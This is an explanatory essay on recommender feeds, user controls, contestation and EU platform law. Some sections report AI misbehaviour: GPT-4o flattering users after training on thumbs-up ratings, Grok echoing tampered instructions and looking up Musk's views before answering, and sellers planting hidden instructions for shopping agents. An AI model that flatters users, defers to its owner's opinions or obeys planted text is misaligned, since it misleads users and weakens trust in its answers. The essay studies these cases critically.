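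### Whether an explanation matches the computation

A notice can be true and still fail to explain the ranking. Suppose X told the viewer of post B, "You are seeing this because you like posts of this kind." She does sometimes like them, but B would still score 0.133 and beat A if the predicted chance of a like were zero. Now suppose the notice said "because you often reply to posts of this kind". Without the reply term, B would fall to −0.107 and she would see A. Only the notice about replies is faithful to the computation, in the sense that removing the factor it names would change the result.

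Anyone with the viewer's numbers can run this test on the formula, but it is much harder to run on the model that produced those numbers. The 5% may come from her own replies last week or from the replies of people with similar histories. To find out, X would have to alter her record and run the model again, or use tools for looking inside a network, which have had mixed success even on language models. A notice can therefore describe the weighted sum accurately and still include only a guess about how the model produced the numbers in it.

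Facebook's explanations of why users see an advertisement are easier to check, because researchers can place the advertisements themselves. For *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues targeted advertisements at volunteers and compared the criteria they had chosen with the explanations the volunteers received. Each explanation named at most one of the characteristics the advertiser had selected, and tended to name one that many users shared. An advertiser who targeted people by something sensitive could therefore hide this by adding a criterion that nearly everybody met. Users had no way to notice that the explanations were incomplete. Facebook's explanations may have improved since then, and targeting an advertisement is simpler than ranking a feed.

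An explanation of a post's score may also fail to explain its position on the screen. JOPR found that after X has ranked the posts, a separate component arranges them around the advertisements. By default it sorts posts by whether they are safe for advertisers' brands, and it may move ordinary posts so that advertisements appear only beside suitable ones. The company's interest in advertising therefore changes what people see, even though the scoring formula has no term for revenue. Readers can learn this from the code but not from the weights alone.

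### The instructions given to Grok

For an AI assistant, the closest thing to a published formula is the set of written instructions its company gives it, often called a system prompt. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI runs on X, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. It promised stricter review of such changes and began publishing the instructions on GitHub.

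Unlike published weights, published instructions make sense to anyone who can read English. If the public copy had updated automatically, a reader could have found the South African passage on the day somebody added it. But the copy is only useful if it matches what the company runs. A commenter in mxstbr's forum thread *Source code for the X recommendation algorithm* noted that the version xAI publishes may not be the one in use. The doubt was reasonable, since in July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public replies and xAI blamed outdated instructions that an update had reactivated.

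Even a complete and current copy of the assistant's instructions would leave out most of what determines an answer, including the tendencies the model acquired in training and the posts and web pages the assistant retrieves while answering. So instructions that never mention an insurer are weak evidence that the assistant doesn't favour one.

The programmer Simon Willison documented such a case in July 2025. He asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. The instructions he got the model to display told it to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question, but didn't tell it to search for Musk's views. Willison thought the behaviour was probably unintended, and that the model had inferred whose opinion to look up from which company had built it. xAI later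 added an instruction telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

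## Whether users' feedback can change what a system pursues

Someone who reads X's published weights learns the written objective of her feed but can't edit it. She can give feedback, explicitly or implicitly, by skipping a clip, liking a post, tapping "not interested" or typing in a topic she wants more of. Such feedback can improve a feed a great deal without changing its goal.

### Three places where feedback can act

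In a feed like X's, feedback might change which items the system considers, what it predicts about the user, or the weights in its scoring formula. Of these, only the weights express the written objective.

In the invented example, the accident clip scored 0.42 and the gardening clip 0.35. The weights were 1 for a like, 10 for a reply, 20 for a share and −50 for "not interested". If the woman mutes a word in the accident clip's caption, the software drops the clip before scoring it. If she taps "not interested" on a few such clips, and the model raises its estimate of the chance that she will do so again from 1% to 2%, the clip's score falls to −0.08. In both cases the software picks the gardening clip, as it did when an engineer halved the weight on replies.

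The next evening, the pool includes a video of two neighbours screaming at each other. The model predicts a 1% chance of a like, 6% of a reply, 1% of a share and 0.5% of "not interested", which gives a score of 0.56. The video beats the gardening clip even if she has muted accidents and taught the model that she dislikes them, because a reply still counts for ten times as much as a like. With the engineer's lower weight on replies, the video scores 0.26, below the gardening clip's 0.30. Her feedback removed the accidents, but only the engineer's change affected the system's preference for posts that get replies.

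Most of the controls listed in Meta's *User Control*, updated in March 2026, affect the pool or the predictions. Meta doesn't publish its formula, so the right-hand column is inferred from Meta's description of each control.

| Control on Meta's apps | What it probably changes |
|---|---|
| Hidden words, muting, blocking | Items considered |
| Pausing suggested posts for 30 days | Items considered |
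| Political content setting | Items considered |
| "Interested", "Not interested", hiding a post | Predictions about the user |
| Chronological feed | Replaces the formula with a sort by date |
| Daily time limit | Nothing in the ranking; it reminds the user to stop |

Users can get a different objective only by switching to a chronological feed or to the option without profiling that EU law requires the largest platforms to offer, and they can't adjust the objective they switch to. A formula like X's includes a weight for "not interested", so complaints are part of the objective, but the company decides how much a complaint counts relative to a reply.

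### "Your Algorithm" and "Dear Algo"

Two recent controls let people describe in words what they want. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced "Your Algorithm" on 10 December 2025 for Reels, its short videos. Instagram extended it to the Explore page on 15 April 2026 and to the main feed on 10 June. It shows users an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations. They can ask for more or less of a topic or add a new one, and the change applies across the app. Some posts carry a label such as "From Running", which shows that Instagram recommended them because of a listed interest.

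This is more informative than a notice that her activity affects her feed, and she can partly check it by removing "running" and counting the labelled posts that remain. But she can't see how much a topic counts compared with her viewing time, or ask Instagram to rank posts by something other than what it has chosen. Asking for less football doesn't affect whether the feed favours football videos that start arguments.

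Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes a similar control for Threads, its text-based network. Meta launched the feature in February in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. A user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what she wants to see more or less of, and her feed adjusts for three days. Users can also repost another person's request to apply it to their own feeds. The feature suits someone avoiding spoilers for a television series, but not someone who wants to see fewer accidents because her brother died in one, since she would have to make the request publicly and repeat it every three days.

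A list of inferred topics also raises the question of how the system inferred them. In *Presumptuous aim attribution, conformity, and the ethics of artificial social cognition*, the philosopher King (2019) calls it presumptuous to attribute an aim to someone on the crucial premise that she will want what superficially similar people want. In his example, a university administrator has to place a student, Celina, in one of three jobs. He picks sales because he thinks most women are too unassertive to monitor a car park, and because she looks cheerful in her photograph. Celina would have chosen sales for her own reasons, yet something still seems wrong with how he decided. King argues that collaborative filtering makes the same kind of inference automatically and on a far larger scale.

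The comparison is a little unfair, because a feed may have years of a user's own reactions, whereas the administrator had a photograph. But when a feed suggests a topic the user has never encountered, much of the evidence must come from other people.

King's point about overly specific aims is harder to answer. A woman who only wants to do something outdoors might agree to a friend's suggestion of water skiing as readily as she would have agreed to a hike. If a feed made the suggestion, it would log an interest in water skiing and offer her more of it, and she might well develop the interest. If she later looked through her topics, she would notice one that was plainly wrong, but "water skiing" would look right to her. King expects reliance on such systems to gradually make people more alike, though he doesn't conclude that recommenders do more harm than good.

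### Whether the buttons work

The best-known test of feedback buttons is *Does this button work?*, published in 2022 by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. The study's 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. *Meager and inadequate*, the quantitative part of the study, explains that the researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. In four groups, the button sent YouTube feedback, with a different kind for each group. In the fifth, it sent nothing.

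The researchers then paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube recommended afterwards, and counted a pair as a bad recommendation if the two were too similar. Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs, which an early version of a machine learning model had helped to select as likely matches. Among those pairs, the feedback prevented the following shares of bad recommendations:

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
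|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

The most effective control is "don't recommend channel", which is also the one that most resembles a filter on the items the system considers. In the group that sent no feedback, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the rejected video's channel. The control cut this to 0.1%, though a user might have expected zero.

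Mozilla concluded that the controls were inadequate, which fits what its volunteers felt. DataEthics' *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective* reports that 39.3% of those surveyed thought the controls had no effect. But similarity is an imperfect measure of what people don't want, since someone who rejects one Fox News segment may be happy to watch another. Bad recommendations were also rare, at about 2.3% of all pairs in the group that sent no feedback, according to Mozilla's model. If the 43% reduction held for all pairs, "don't recommend channel" would reduce bad recommendations from 23 in a thousand to 13. Mozilla also suggested that YouTube isn't really interested in what its users want. Weak controls are poor evidence for that claim about the company's aim, since the cause could equally be bad engineering.

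A newer audit found much stronger effects on TikTok. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran scripted accounts on emulated phones and cloned them by replaying one account's viewing history to TikTok's servers under another account's name, which let them treat accounts with identical histories differently. An account first watched videos on one topic until they filled much of its feed. Some clones then skipped every video, while others watched the videos on that topic and afterwards marked them "Not Interested".

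TikTok's feed did respond to feedback. In an initial test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that watched them and then tapped "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that for an account with no interest in cooking. In fifteen further runs on three topics, tapping "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in ten and about equally well in five.

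Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts stop objecting and start watching videos on the topic again. They counted a relapse if such an account received significantly more videos on the topic than one that kept objecting.

| Topic | Share of feed before any objection | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after tapping "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
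| Fitness | 38% | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

A relapse isn't necessarily a fault, because people change their minds about cooking. But if someone is trying to give up gambling, the feed would be treating one weak evening as a change of mind.

The two audits don't contradict each other. The scripted accounts had one interest and objected to every video about it over a run of 200, whereas Mozilla's volunteers had long histories and objected only when they chose to. The controls seem able to work for people who use them persistently, but few people do. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) reports that, in data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, only about 29% of users gave negative feedback on even one video, though they watched 7,417 videos each on average. TikTok's button is also hidden in the "Share" menu or behind a long press. Mozilla's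 more visible button roughly doubled the rate of feedback, and people who had it didn't watch significantly less.

Social Media Today predicted that few people would use "Your Algorithm" and that such controls mostly reassure people by existing. It gave no usage figures, but researchers could test whether the controls have that effect. *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned experiment in which 500 people would get different degrees of control over a news site. All of them would then see the same twelve headlines, so anyone who felt more in control would be mistaken. The paper reports no results.

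Making feedback easier to give helped a great deal in one small trial. For *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that detects when someone dislikes a video after watching several like it, and prompts her to say whether she wants to avoid the topic. Fifteen people took part for ten days. Those who got the prompts refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those who had to remember to do it themselves. Videos they wanted made up 49.3% of their feeds, compared with 20.3% without the prompts.

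Compass doesn't change YouTube's objective either. It simulates viewing behaviour so that YouTube's model makes different predictions, and it inserts and removes videos on the page. A user has to run a second program that feeds YouTube false data, which suggests that the official controls allow little.

### What people do and what they say they want

All these tests measure whether the feed matched what users said they wanted, whereas platforms mostly judge a feed by how users behave. Neither stated wishes nor behaviour is the same as a person's interests.

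Users' behaviour is a misleading guide to what they want because much of it is quick and automatic. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports on 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from sources that a rating company considers unreliable. They blamed the algorithm for ranking by engagement. The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers excluded people who didn't have one.

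*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) found that people sometimes like a post or follow an account to tell the algorithm something, rather than because they enjoyed the content. The software can't distinguish such a like from a sincere one. One participant said that marking many similar posts "not interested" made the feed more varied and encouraged people to spend more time on it. Users who give negative feedback to resist a system's objective can therefore end up serving it.

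What people say they want can also mislead, because they may give the answer that sounds respectable. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this by asking participants to design a news feed for an invented person. The participants chose accuracy and diversity, balanced against what that person would find engaging. But people often recommend to others what they wouldn't read themselves. Many also don't know what they want until they see it, or can't put it into words. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed people about their preferences and built feeds from the answers. Participants preferred the new feed 40% of the time and the baseline feed 38% of the time, with strong preferences in both directions.

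Suppose a nurse says she wants documentaries but watches comedy after every night shift. Her statement may reflect who she would like to be, and the comedy may be doing her good. If she watches gambling tips instead, her statement is probably the better guide. A system that always followed her words, or always followed her behaviour, would fail her in one of these cases. Barua and colleagues aim for what they call reflective preferences, which people form by considering their goals while seeing what they actually watch. This seems a better standard than words or behaviour alone, but whoever decides when to prompt her, and about what, gains some influence over her answer.

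### Ranking by stated values

Re-ranking by values lets users change the ranking weights, which few other controls do. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues use a language model to label how strongly each post expresses each of 19 values, and the user sets a weight for each value. A post's score is again a weighted sum. Suppose a post about neighbours helping after a flood rates 3 for caring and 1 for novelty, and a post about a celebrity feud rates 0 and 4. If a user sets caring at 1 and novelty at −0.5, the flood post scores 2.5 and the feud post scores −2. With caring at 0.2 and novelty at 1, the scores are 1.6 and 4, and the feud post ranks first.

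In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed each person two rankings of their own X feed and asked them to pick out the one based on their values. People could do this, though less well when they had adjusted many values at once. Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the new order was almost uncorrelated with X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 means identical. So users can change a written objective and see the result. The experiments tested whether people recognised the feed, however, and don't establish that they preferred it or would be happier with it after a month.

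The user's objective also controls only the last step of selection. *Alexandria* (2025) describes a similar extension that collects about 70 posts from the "For You" feed and reorders them. X has already chosen those posts for engagement, so a post that attracts little engagement may never reach the extension, even if the user would have valued it highly. The language model that labels the posts is another network whose errors the user can't easily detect.

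The Stanford-led team that measured the mismatch between X's feed and its users' values has released a re-ranking extension for Chrome. Stanford HAI reports that Ziv Epstein says the extension isn't a cure-all and could produce feeds that mostly echo people's tastes. His colleague Michael Bernstein doesn't want feeds that pander to people by showing them only what they agree with.

Their worry is partly right. Values aren't opinions, so someone who asks for more caring posts could get them from both parties. But values and party go together to some extent, and when Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, much of what disappeared came from the other side. The Stanford team mentions an alternative algorithm that favours posts whose shared values bridge such divides. This would make feeds less of an echo chamber, but it would give some users a feed they didn't ask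 for. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also acknowledge that a platform or government could use the same method to impose its own values on everyone.

### How users' ratings made a chatbot flatter them

Users' feedback can change an AI assistant's underlying model, because developers train on it. This went wrong publicly in April 2025, as OpenAI described the following month in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear.

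On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's explanation concerns the reward signals used in training, which score the model's answers and so act as its written objective. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought this useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

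Invented numbers show how this can happen without anyone choosing flattery. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for w times as much as the main signal, the totals are

frank: 0.8 + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.9w

The frank answer scores higher when w is below 0.5, and the flattering answer scores higher when w is above 0.5. An engineer who raises w from 0.4 to 0.6 may think she is listening to users a little more, but training now favors the flattering answer instead of the frank one.

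OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. Asking users whether they liked the model couldn't have revealed the problem, because a sycophantic model behaves in ways that users like.

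OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and several changes arrived together, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. It is also unclear whether the model had learned a goal of pleasing people or only a habit of agreeing with them. Flattering one user and stoking another's anger could both serve a goal of winning approval, but a habit of agreeing would also produce both.

Feedback did change what OpenAI's system pursued, in a direction that the company didn't intend and that many users disliked once they noticed it. The feedback included thumbs-up ratings, which users give deliberately, so replacing clicks with explicit ratings isn't enough to prevent the problem. Users rated one answer at a time, not whether the assistant should agree with everybody.

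### Letting someone else choose the objective

A user could choose a feed built by somebody else rather than adjust a company's objective. On Bluesky, a social network similar to X, users can subscribe to different feed algorithms or make their own with tools such as Skyfeed and Graze. A birdwatcher could run a feed that ranks sightings by date and rarity, and anyone who liked that objective could subscribe.

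Barua and colleagues cite research that only a small fraction of users on platforms with custom feeds ever build one, and they point out that such feeds lose the benefit of predictions learned from large amounts of behaviour. But subscribing to a feed takes much less effort than building one, so a few enthusiasts could supply many others. The person who runs a feed has aims too, and might take money to promote certain posts. The user's main protection is that she can switch feeds without leaving her friends, though she will do so only if she notices that something is wrong. She can't switch this way if one company controls both the network and the ranking.

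A personal AI agent would filter what several platforms offer according to its user's instructions. Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, observes that the user, the agent and the platform would then each have their own objective. For example, the user wants a light laptop with a long battery life, the agent turns this into rules such as under 1.2 kg and at least 16 hours, and the platform's objective is to make sales. The agent would reject a 1.21 kg laptop that runs for 22 hours, although the user might have loved it. If the user asked more vaguely for a reliable work laptop, the agent might buy the cheapest one with decent reviews.

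In *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026), Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues at Spotify expect sellers to adapt too, by inflating product data and planting hidden instructions in text that agents read. The researchers argue that people can safely delegate a decision when they can state their preferences, check the outcome and tolerate a mistake. Reordering printer paper meets all three conditions. A morning news briefing meets them only in part, so they would have the agent select and the human judge. They leave "What should I watch tonight?" mostly to the human. Both this paper and Sun's are position papers without experiments, and Sun defines the agent as one that acts exclusively for its user, which assumes the very thing a user would most want to know.

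The same conditions determine how well she can check the agent's goal. She can compare a flight's price with others, but a news briefing doesn't show her what the agent left out. So she is least able to check the agent when it selects her news, which is where she first worried about a hidden goal in her feed. And if the developer trains the agent on her ratings, it may learn to please her, as GPT-4o learned to please its users.

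One advantage of an agent over a feed is that a user can test it by swapping names, as with the insurers. She could ask it for the ten most important of a hundred headlines, then swap the names of the two parties in the headlines and ask again. This test won't reveal what the platforms withheld before the agent saw the hundred.

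## How people can contest a system's goal

Contestation means challenging an output, a rule or a goal before someone who must answer and can change it. It needs a person with standing (a recognised right to complain), a ground for the complaint, a body that has to respond, and a remedy. A driver who gets a parking ticket has all of these. The ticket is in her name, she can argue that a tree hid the sign, a tribunal must hear her, and it can cancel the fine. When a user taps "not interested", however, nobody at the company has to read or answer her objection.

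The driver might instead object to the rule against parking in that street, or to the council's goal, if she suspects that it put up the sign to raise money. The tribunal will cancel a ticket but is unlikely to examine the council's motives, so she needs a court, a newspaper or an election to challenge those. In the feed, the accident clip is an output, the exemption that let it past the violence filter is a rule, and ranking by engagement is a goal. A successful complaint about the clip would not change the exemption or the ranking.

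Suppose the woman objects to being kept scrolling but has no complaint about any clip. She opened the app on Sunday meaning to spend ten minutes and closed it two hours later, after watching 360 clips at 20 seconds each. She enjoyed most of them and found none offensive. If a moderator had removed any one of them, the feed would have shown another in its place, and she would have lost the same two hours.

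In *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, Isola (2026) argues that "addictive design" is a property of the whole service. Endless scrolling and autoplay remove the points where people would stop, notifications bring them back, and the recommender finds what is likely to hold each person's attention. Users don't know when the next rewarding clip will come, which Isola compares to a slot machine. She also says the term still lacks a precise definition, which makes it hard to use as grounds for a complaint.

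### Proposals for contestable systems

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that individuals should have a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the principle that an authority must give a fair hearing to the person it decides against. They classify such rights by whether the law sets out the procedure in detail or only states a general standard, and by whether it gives people only a procedure or also a substantive right, meaning an entitlement to a particular result if the facts are as they claim. The outcome of the Sunday case depends on the second distinction. If the woman has only a right to a procedure, she gets a hearing, at which the company replies that the feed worked as designed. She needs a right to a result, such as a feed that ends when she has asked it to.

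*Contestable AI by Design*, by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, proposes that people should be able to intervene throughout a system's life, not only appeal afterwards. Based on a review of earlier literature, it recommends system features, such as human review on request and tools that let outsiders examine the system, and practices for developers, such as drawing on disagreement during design. Early intervention suits disputes about goals better than an appeal does, because people should dispute a written objective before engineers have built a product around it. The paper synthesizes proposals but does not test whether they work.

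*Interrogating the Black Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves, 2021) proposes questioning an opaque system through a structured dialogue between two programs. An "investigator" puts queries to a "suspect", which answers for the system, and a third component decides whether the answers comply with a written policy. The paper's example is a film recommender trained on a standard set of ratings. Independent action films directed by women are rare in the data, so the recommender may make poor suggestions to people who like them. The policy therefore requires that when the input is such a film, the ten recommended films cover at least ten genres.

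The dialogue then proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The investigator submits a user and a film that the policy covers, and gets back ten recommendations.
2. It records the result as an argument, which pairs the input with a property such as "high variety".
3. It does the same for similar inputs, for example the same user with a film that shares many keywords.
4. If similar inputs give conflicting properties, their arguments "attack" each other, and a formal theory of argument determines which ones stand.

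Aler Tubella and colleagues ask whether a system treats similar inputs similarly, whereas an ordinary audit might accept a system that complies in 90% of cases. Whoever runs the check defines "similar". Anyone can read the resulting exchange, which helps when people dispute the audit itself.

For the woman, the policy might be that a feed must offer an end point after the time she has set. The investigator wouldn't need to know the feed's goal. But someone with authority must first write that policy, and someone must make the company connect its system to the investigator. The method tests whether a system follows a rule people have already agreed on, so it can support a challenge to a goal without deciding which goal would be acceptable.

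### Whether people must understand a goal before they contest it

It seems obvious that people cannot object to a goal without knowing what it is. If a user says that a feed optimises for viewing time, and the company replies that it optimises for "relevance", the user cannot prove the company wrong. Research on inferring goals from behaviour makes the user's position worse, because any ranking is consistent with any goal under some assumption about how the system turns its goal into rankings.

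A user who does not know a feed's goal can still complain about its effects, just as people who live beside a factory can sue over the smell without knowing what the factory makes. If she can show that the feed harms people, the company's account of its goal is at most a defence. She can also rely on a duty to justify decisions. In many countries, an employer who dismisses someone must give a fair reason, and he loses if he gives none, even if the employee never learns why he did it. A law could likewise require a company to show that its ranking is acceptable, and treat silence or a vague answer as a breach.

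Both replies have drawbacks. Outsiders have difficulty demonstrating harm that builds up over months or falls on public life, and the company holds most of the data. A duty to justify helps only where a legislature has created one. People also disagree about what counts as harm, because some who scroll for two hours are glad they did.

People can begin to contest a system's goal without understanding it, but somebody has to understand the mechanism before the challenge can lead to an effective remedy. A court that knows only that a feed keeps people up at night can order the company to reduce night-time use, but it can't specify which weight to change. The company may then comply without changing the objective, for example by adding a reminder that users dismiss.

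### What EU law lets people challenge

Two European Union laws matter most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights to people whose data an organisation uses. The Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes duties on online platforms, and extra duties on "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Provision | What it opens to challenge | Who can use it |
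|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Failure to explain an automated decision | The person concerned |
| GDPR, Article 22 | An automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The person concerned |
| DSA, Articles 20 and 21 | Removing or demoting a post, suspending an account, or ignoring a report | The user who posted or reported |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Failure to assess and reduce risks to society | Mainly the European Commission |
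| DSA, Article 37 | Failure to meet the Act's duties | An outside auditor, once a year |
| DSA, Article 38 | The lack of a feed without profiling | Regulators, and in practice users' groups in court |
| DSA, Article 40 | Refusal to hand over data | Regulators and approved researchers |

Article 22 of the GDPR limits fully automated decisions, and where it permits them it usually gives people the right to a human review and to contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified that right in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure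 and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

For a feed, this would be much better than the usual notice, because the company would have to say something like "if you had not replied to three arguments last week, you would have seen the gardening clip". But Article 22 covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a phone contract meets that threshold, but showing her one unpleasant video probably doesn't. European data-protection authorities have said that targeted advertising usually falls below the threshold too, though it may reach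 it when an advertiser exploits a known vulnerability. A feed that keeps a user scrolling for two hours makes 360 small decisions about her, but the threshold applies to each decision separately.

Articles 20 and 21 of the DSA let users contest only moderation, meaning action against a post or account because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. Article 20 requires platforms to run a complaints system in which software alone may not decide, and Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform. A user can challenge X's decision to demote her post as spam, but not a low ranking that resulted from the model predicting few replies. Viewers can't use these rights to challenge the order of their feeds either.

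Articles 34 and 35 address the goal much more directly. At least once a year, a very large platform must assess the systemic risks that arise from its design, including its recommender, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The risks include effects on elections, children and people's mental well-being. Article 36 adds powers for crises. Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks compliance every year, though the platform chooses and pays the auditor. None of these provisions depends on what the company intended. The Commission may treat being kept scrolling as a risk even if every clip is harmless. That gives the woman grounds to complain to a national regulator, but it is unsettled how far private people can enforce Articles 34 and 35 in court.

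Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators can make a very large platform explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender, and approved researchers can demand internal data to study systemic risks. With this access, researchers could test whether a political boost on X is deliberate or a by-product of optimizing for engagement. Officials and specialists can therefore learn a feed's goal well before its users can.

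Individual rights are also inadequate for contesting a goal because an individual remedy changes too little. If the woman wins, the company changes only her feed. If she worries that the ranking makes politics angrier, she still lives among people whose feeds haven't changed.

### Bits of Freedom against Meta

Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed without profiling. In October 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom persuaded a court that Facebook and Instagram did not offer it properly. TRT World's *Dutch court orders Meta to let users opt out of algorithmic timelines* reports that both apps returned users to the profiled feed whenever they closed the app. The court called this a prohibited "dark pattern", a design that steers people against their own choice. It gave Meta two weeks to provide a direct and simple way to opt out, and ordered it to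 preserve users' choice.

An appeals court upheld the ruling, which covers only users in the Netherlands, on 10 March 2026, according to CNA's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*. It is unclear how much Meta has conceded. El Especialito's *Meta acepta cronologías sin algoritmos en Países Bajos* repeats Bits of Freedom's claim that Meta dropped most of its appeal in January and accepted that it had broken the law. But after the March ruling, Meta told reporters that it was confident it complied with the DSA and that it would fight the case in full proceedings.

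The case had every element needed to contest a system, and nobody had to establish the goal of Meta's feed. Bits of Freedom had standing, and its ground was the duty Meta had not met. The court attached a penalty to its order, and the appeals court doubled that penalty.

Checking whether Meta had complied with the court's orders took months of testing its apps, as Rejo Zenger describes in Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's"). Meta introduced the changes in stages, and two months after many users had them, at least 4% still saw the old version. Meta also shows different groups different designs to find out which works best, so the testers often couldn't tell whether an odd screen was an experiment, a bug or a breach of the orders. They needed help from users, lawyers and technical experts. Zenger concludes that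 Meta now seems to comply with every order, but the case has gone on to the highest court.

Users can now opt out of the profiled feed, but its objective is the same as before, and few may opt out. An unnamed Commission official said that 0.2% of TikTok users choose the feed without personalisation, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026), an Armenian news report. The figure is second-hand, and nobody has published the data behind it. Even if it is roughly right, the other 99.8% aren't necessarily content with the profiled feed. Many may never have found the setting, or may want a personalised feed with a different objective, which Article 38 doesn't offer.

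### The Commission's cases against X, TikTok and Meta

The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, against X. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* gives the amount as £104 million. X was fined for a misleading blue checkmark, a deficient archive of advertisements and a refusal to give researchers public data. All three breaches concern transparency, so X could fix them without changing how it ranks posts. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X to the recommender system.

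The European Commission's cases on addictive design go further. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its recommender. The evidence included TikTok's risk assessments, its internal data and documents, scientific research and interviews with experts on behavioural addiction, according to Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană*. The Commission faulted TikTok for ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. Duffy (2026) reports in *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds* that the Commission reached similar findings about those two platforms in July. Meta disagreed and pointed to its accounts for teenagers, which let parents cap use at 15 minutes a day.

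On 6 November the European Commission, which has the power to demand documents, issued preliminary findings against the ranking in TikTok's "For You" feed. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness or body image. A Greek report, advertising.gr's *Προειδοποίηση της Κομισιόν προς το TikTok για τις επιπτώσεις του αλγορίθμου του*, adds the Commission's view that TikTok's algorithm puts viewing time ahead of a user's choice to see less of something. AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reports that a senior official conceded that the target was the engagement-based business model. The Commission suggests changes that include relying more on explicit preferences and no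 longer using viewing time to recommend videos.

An invented formula shows why these suggestions can change the written objective when a user's taps can't. Suppose a feed scores each clip by adding 0.01 for every second a user is predicted to watch, adding the predicted chance of a like, and subtracting five times the predicted chance of a "not interested" tap. For one user, a weight-loss clip has a predicted watch time of 40 seconds, a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of "not interested". For a gardening clip, the predictions are 10 seconds, 15% and 1%.

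| Change | Weight-loss clip | Gardening clip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Her taps raise the chance of "not interested" on the first clip to 4.8% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| The company doubles the weight on "not interested" | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| The company stops counting viewing time | −0.15 | 0.10 |

Either of the last two changes reverses the order for everyone with similar predictions, but neither alters the company's aim. A firm that earns money from attention could stop rewarding viewing time and reward comments instead, which also keep people in the app. The Commission's further suggestion, that TikTok test its algorithm regularly, is therefore at least as important as the ban on one signal.

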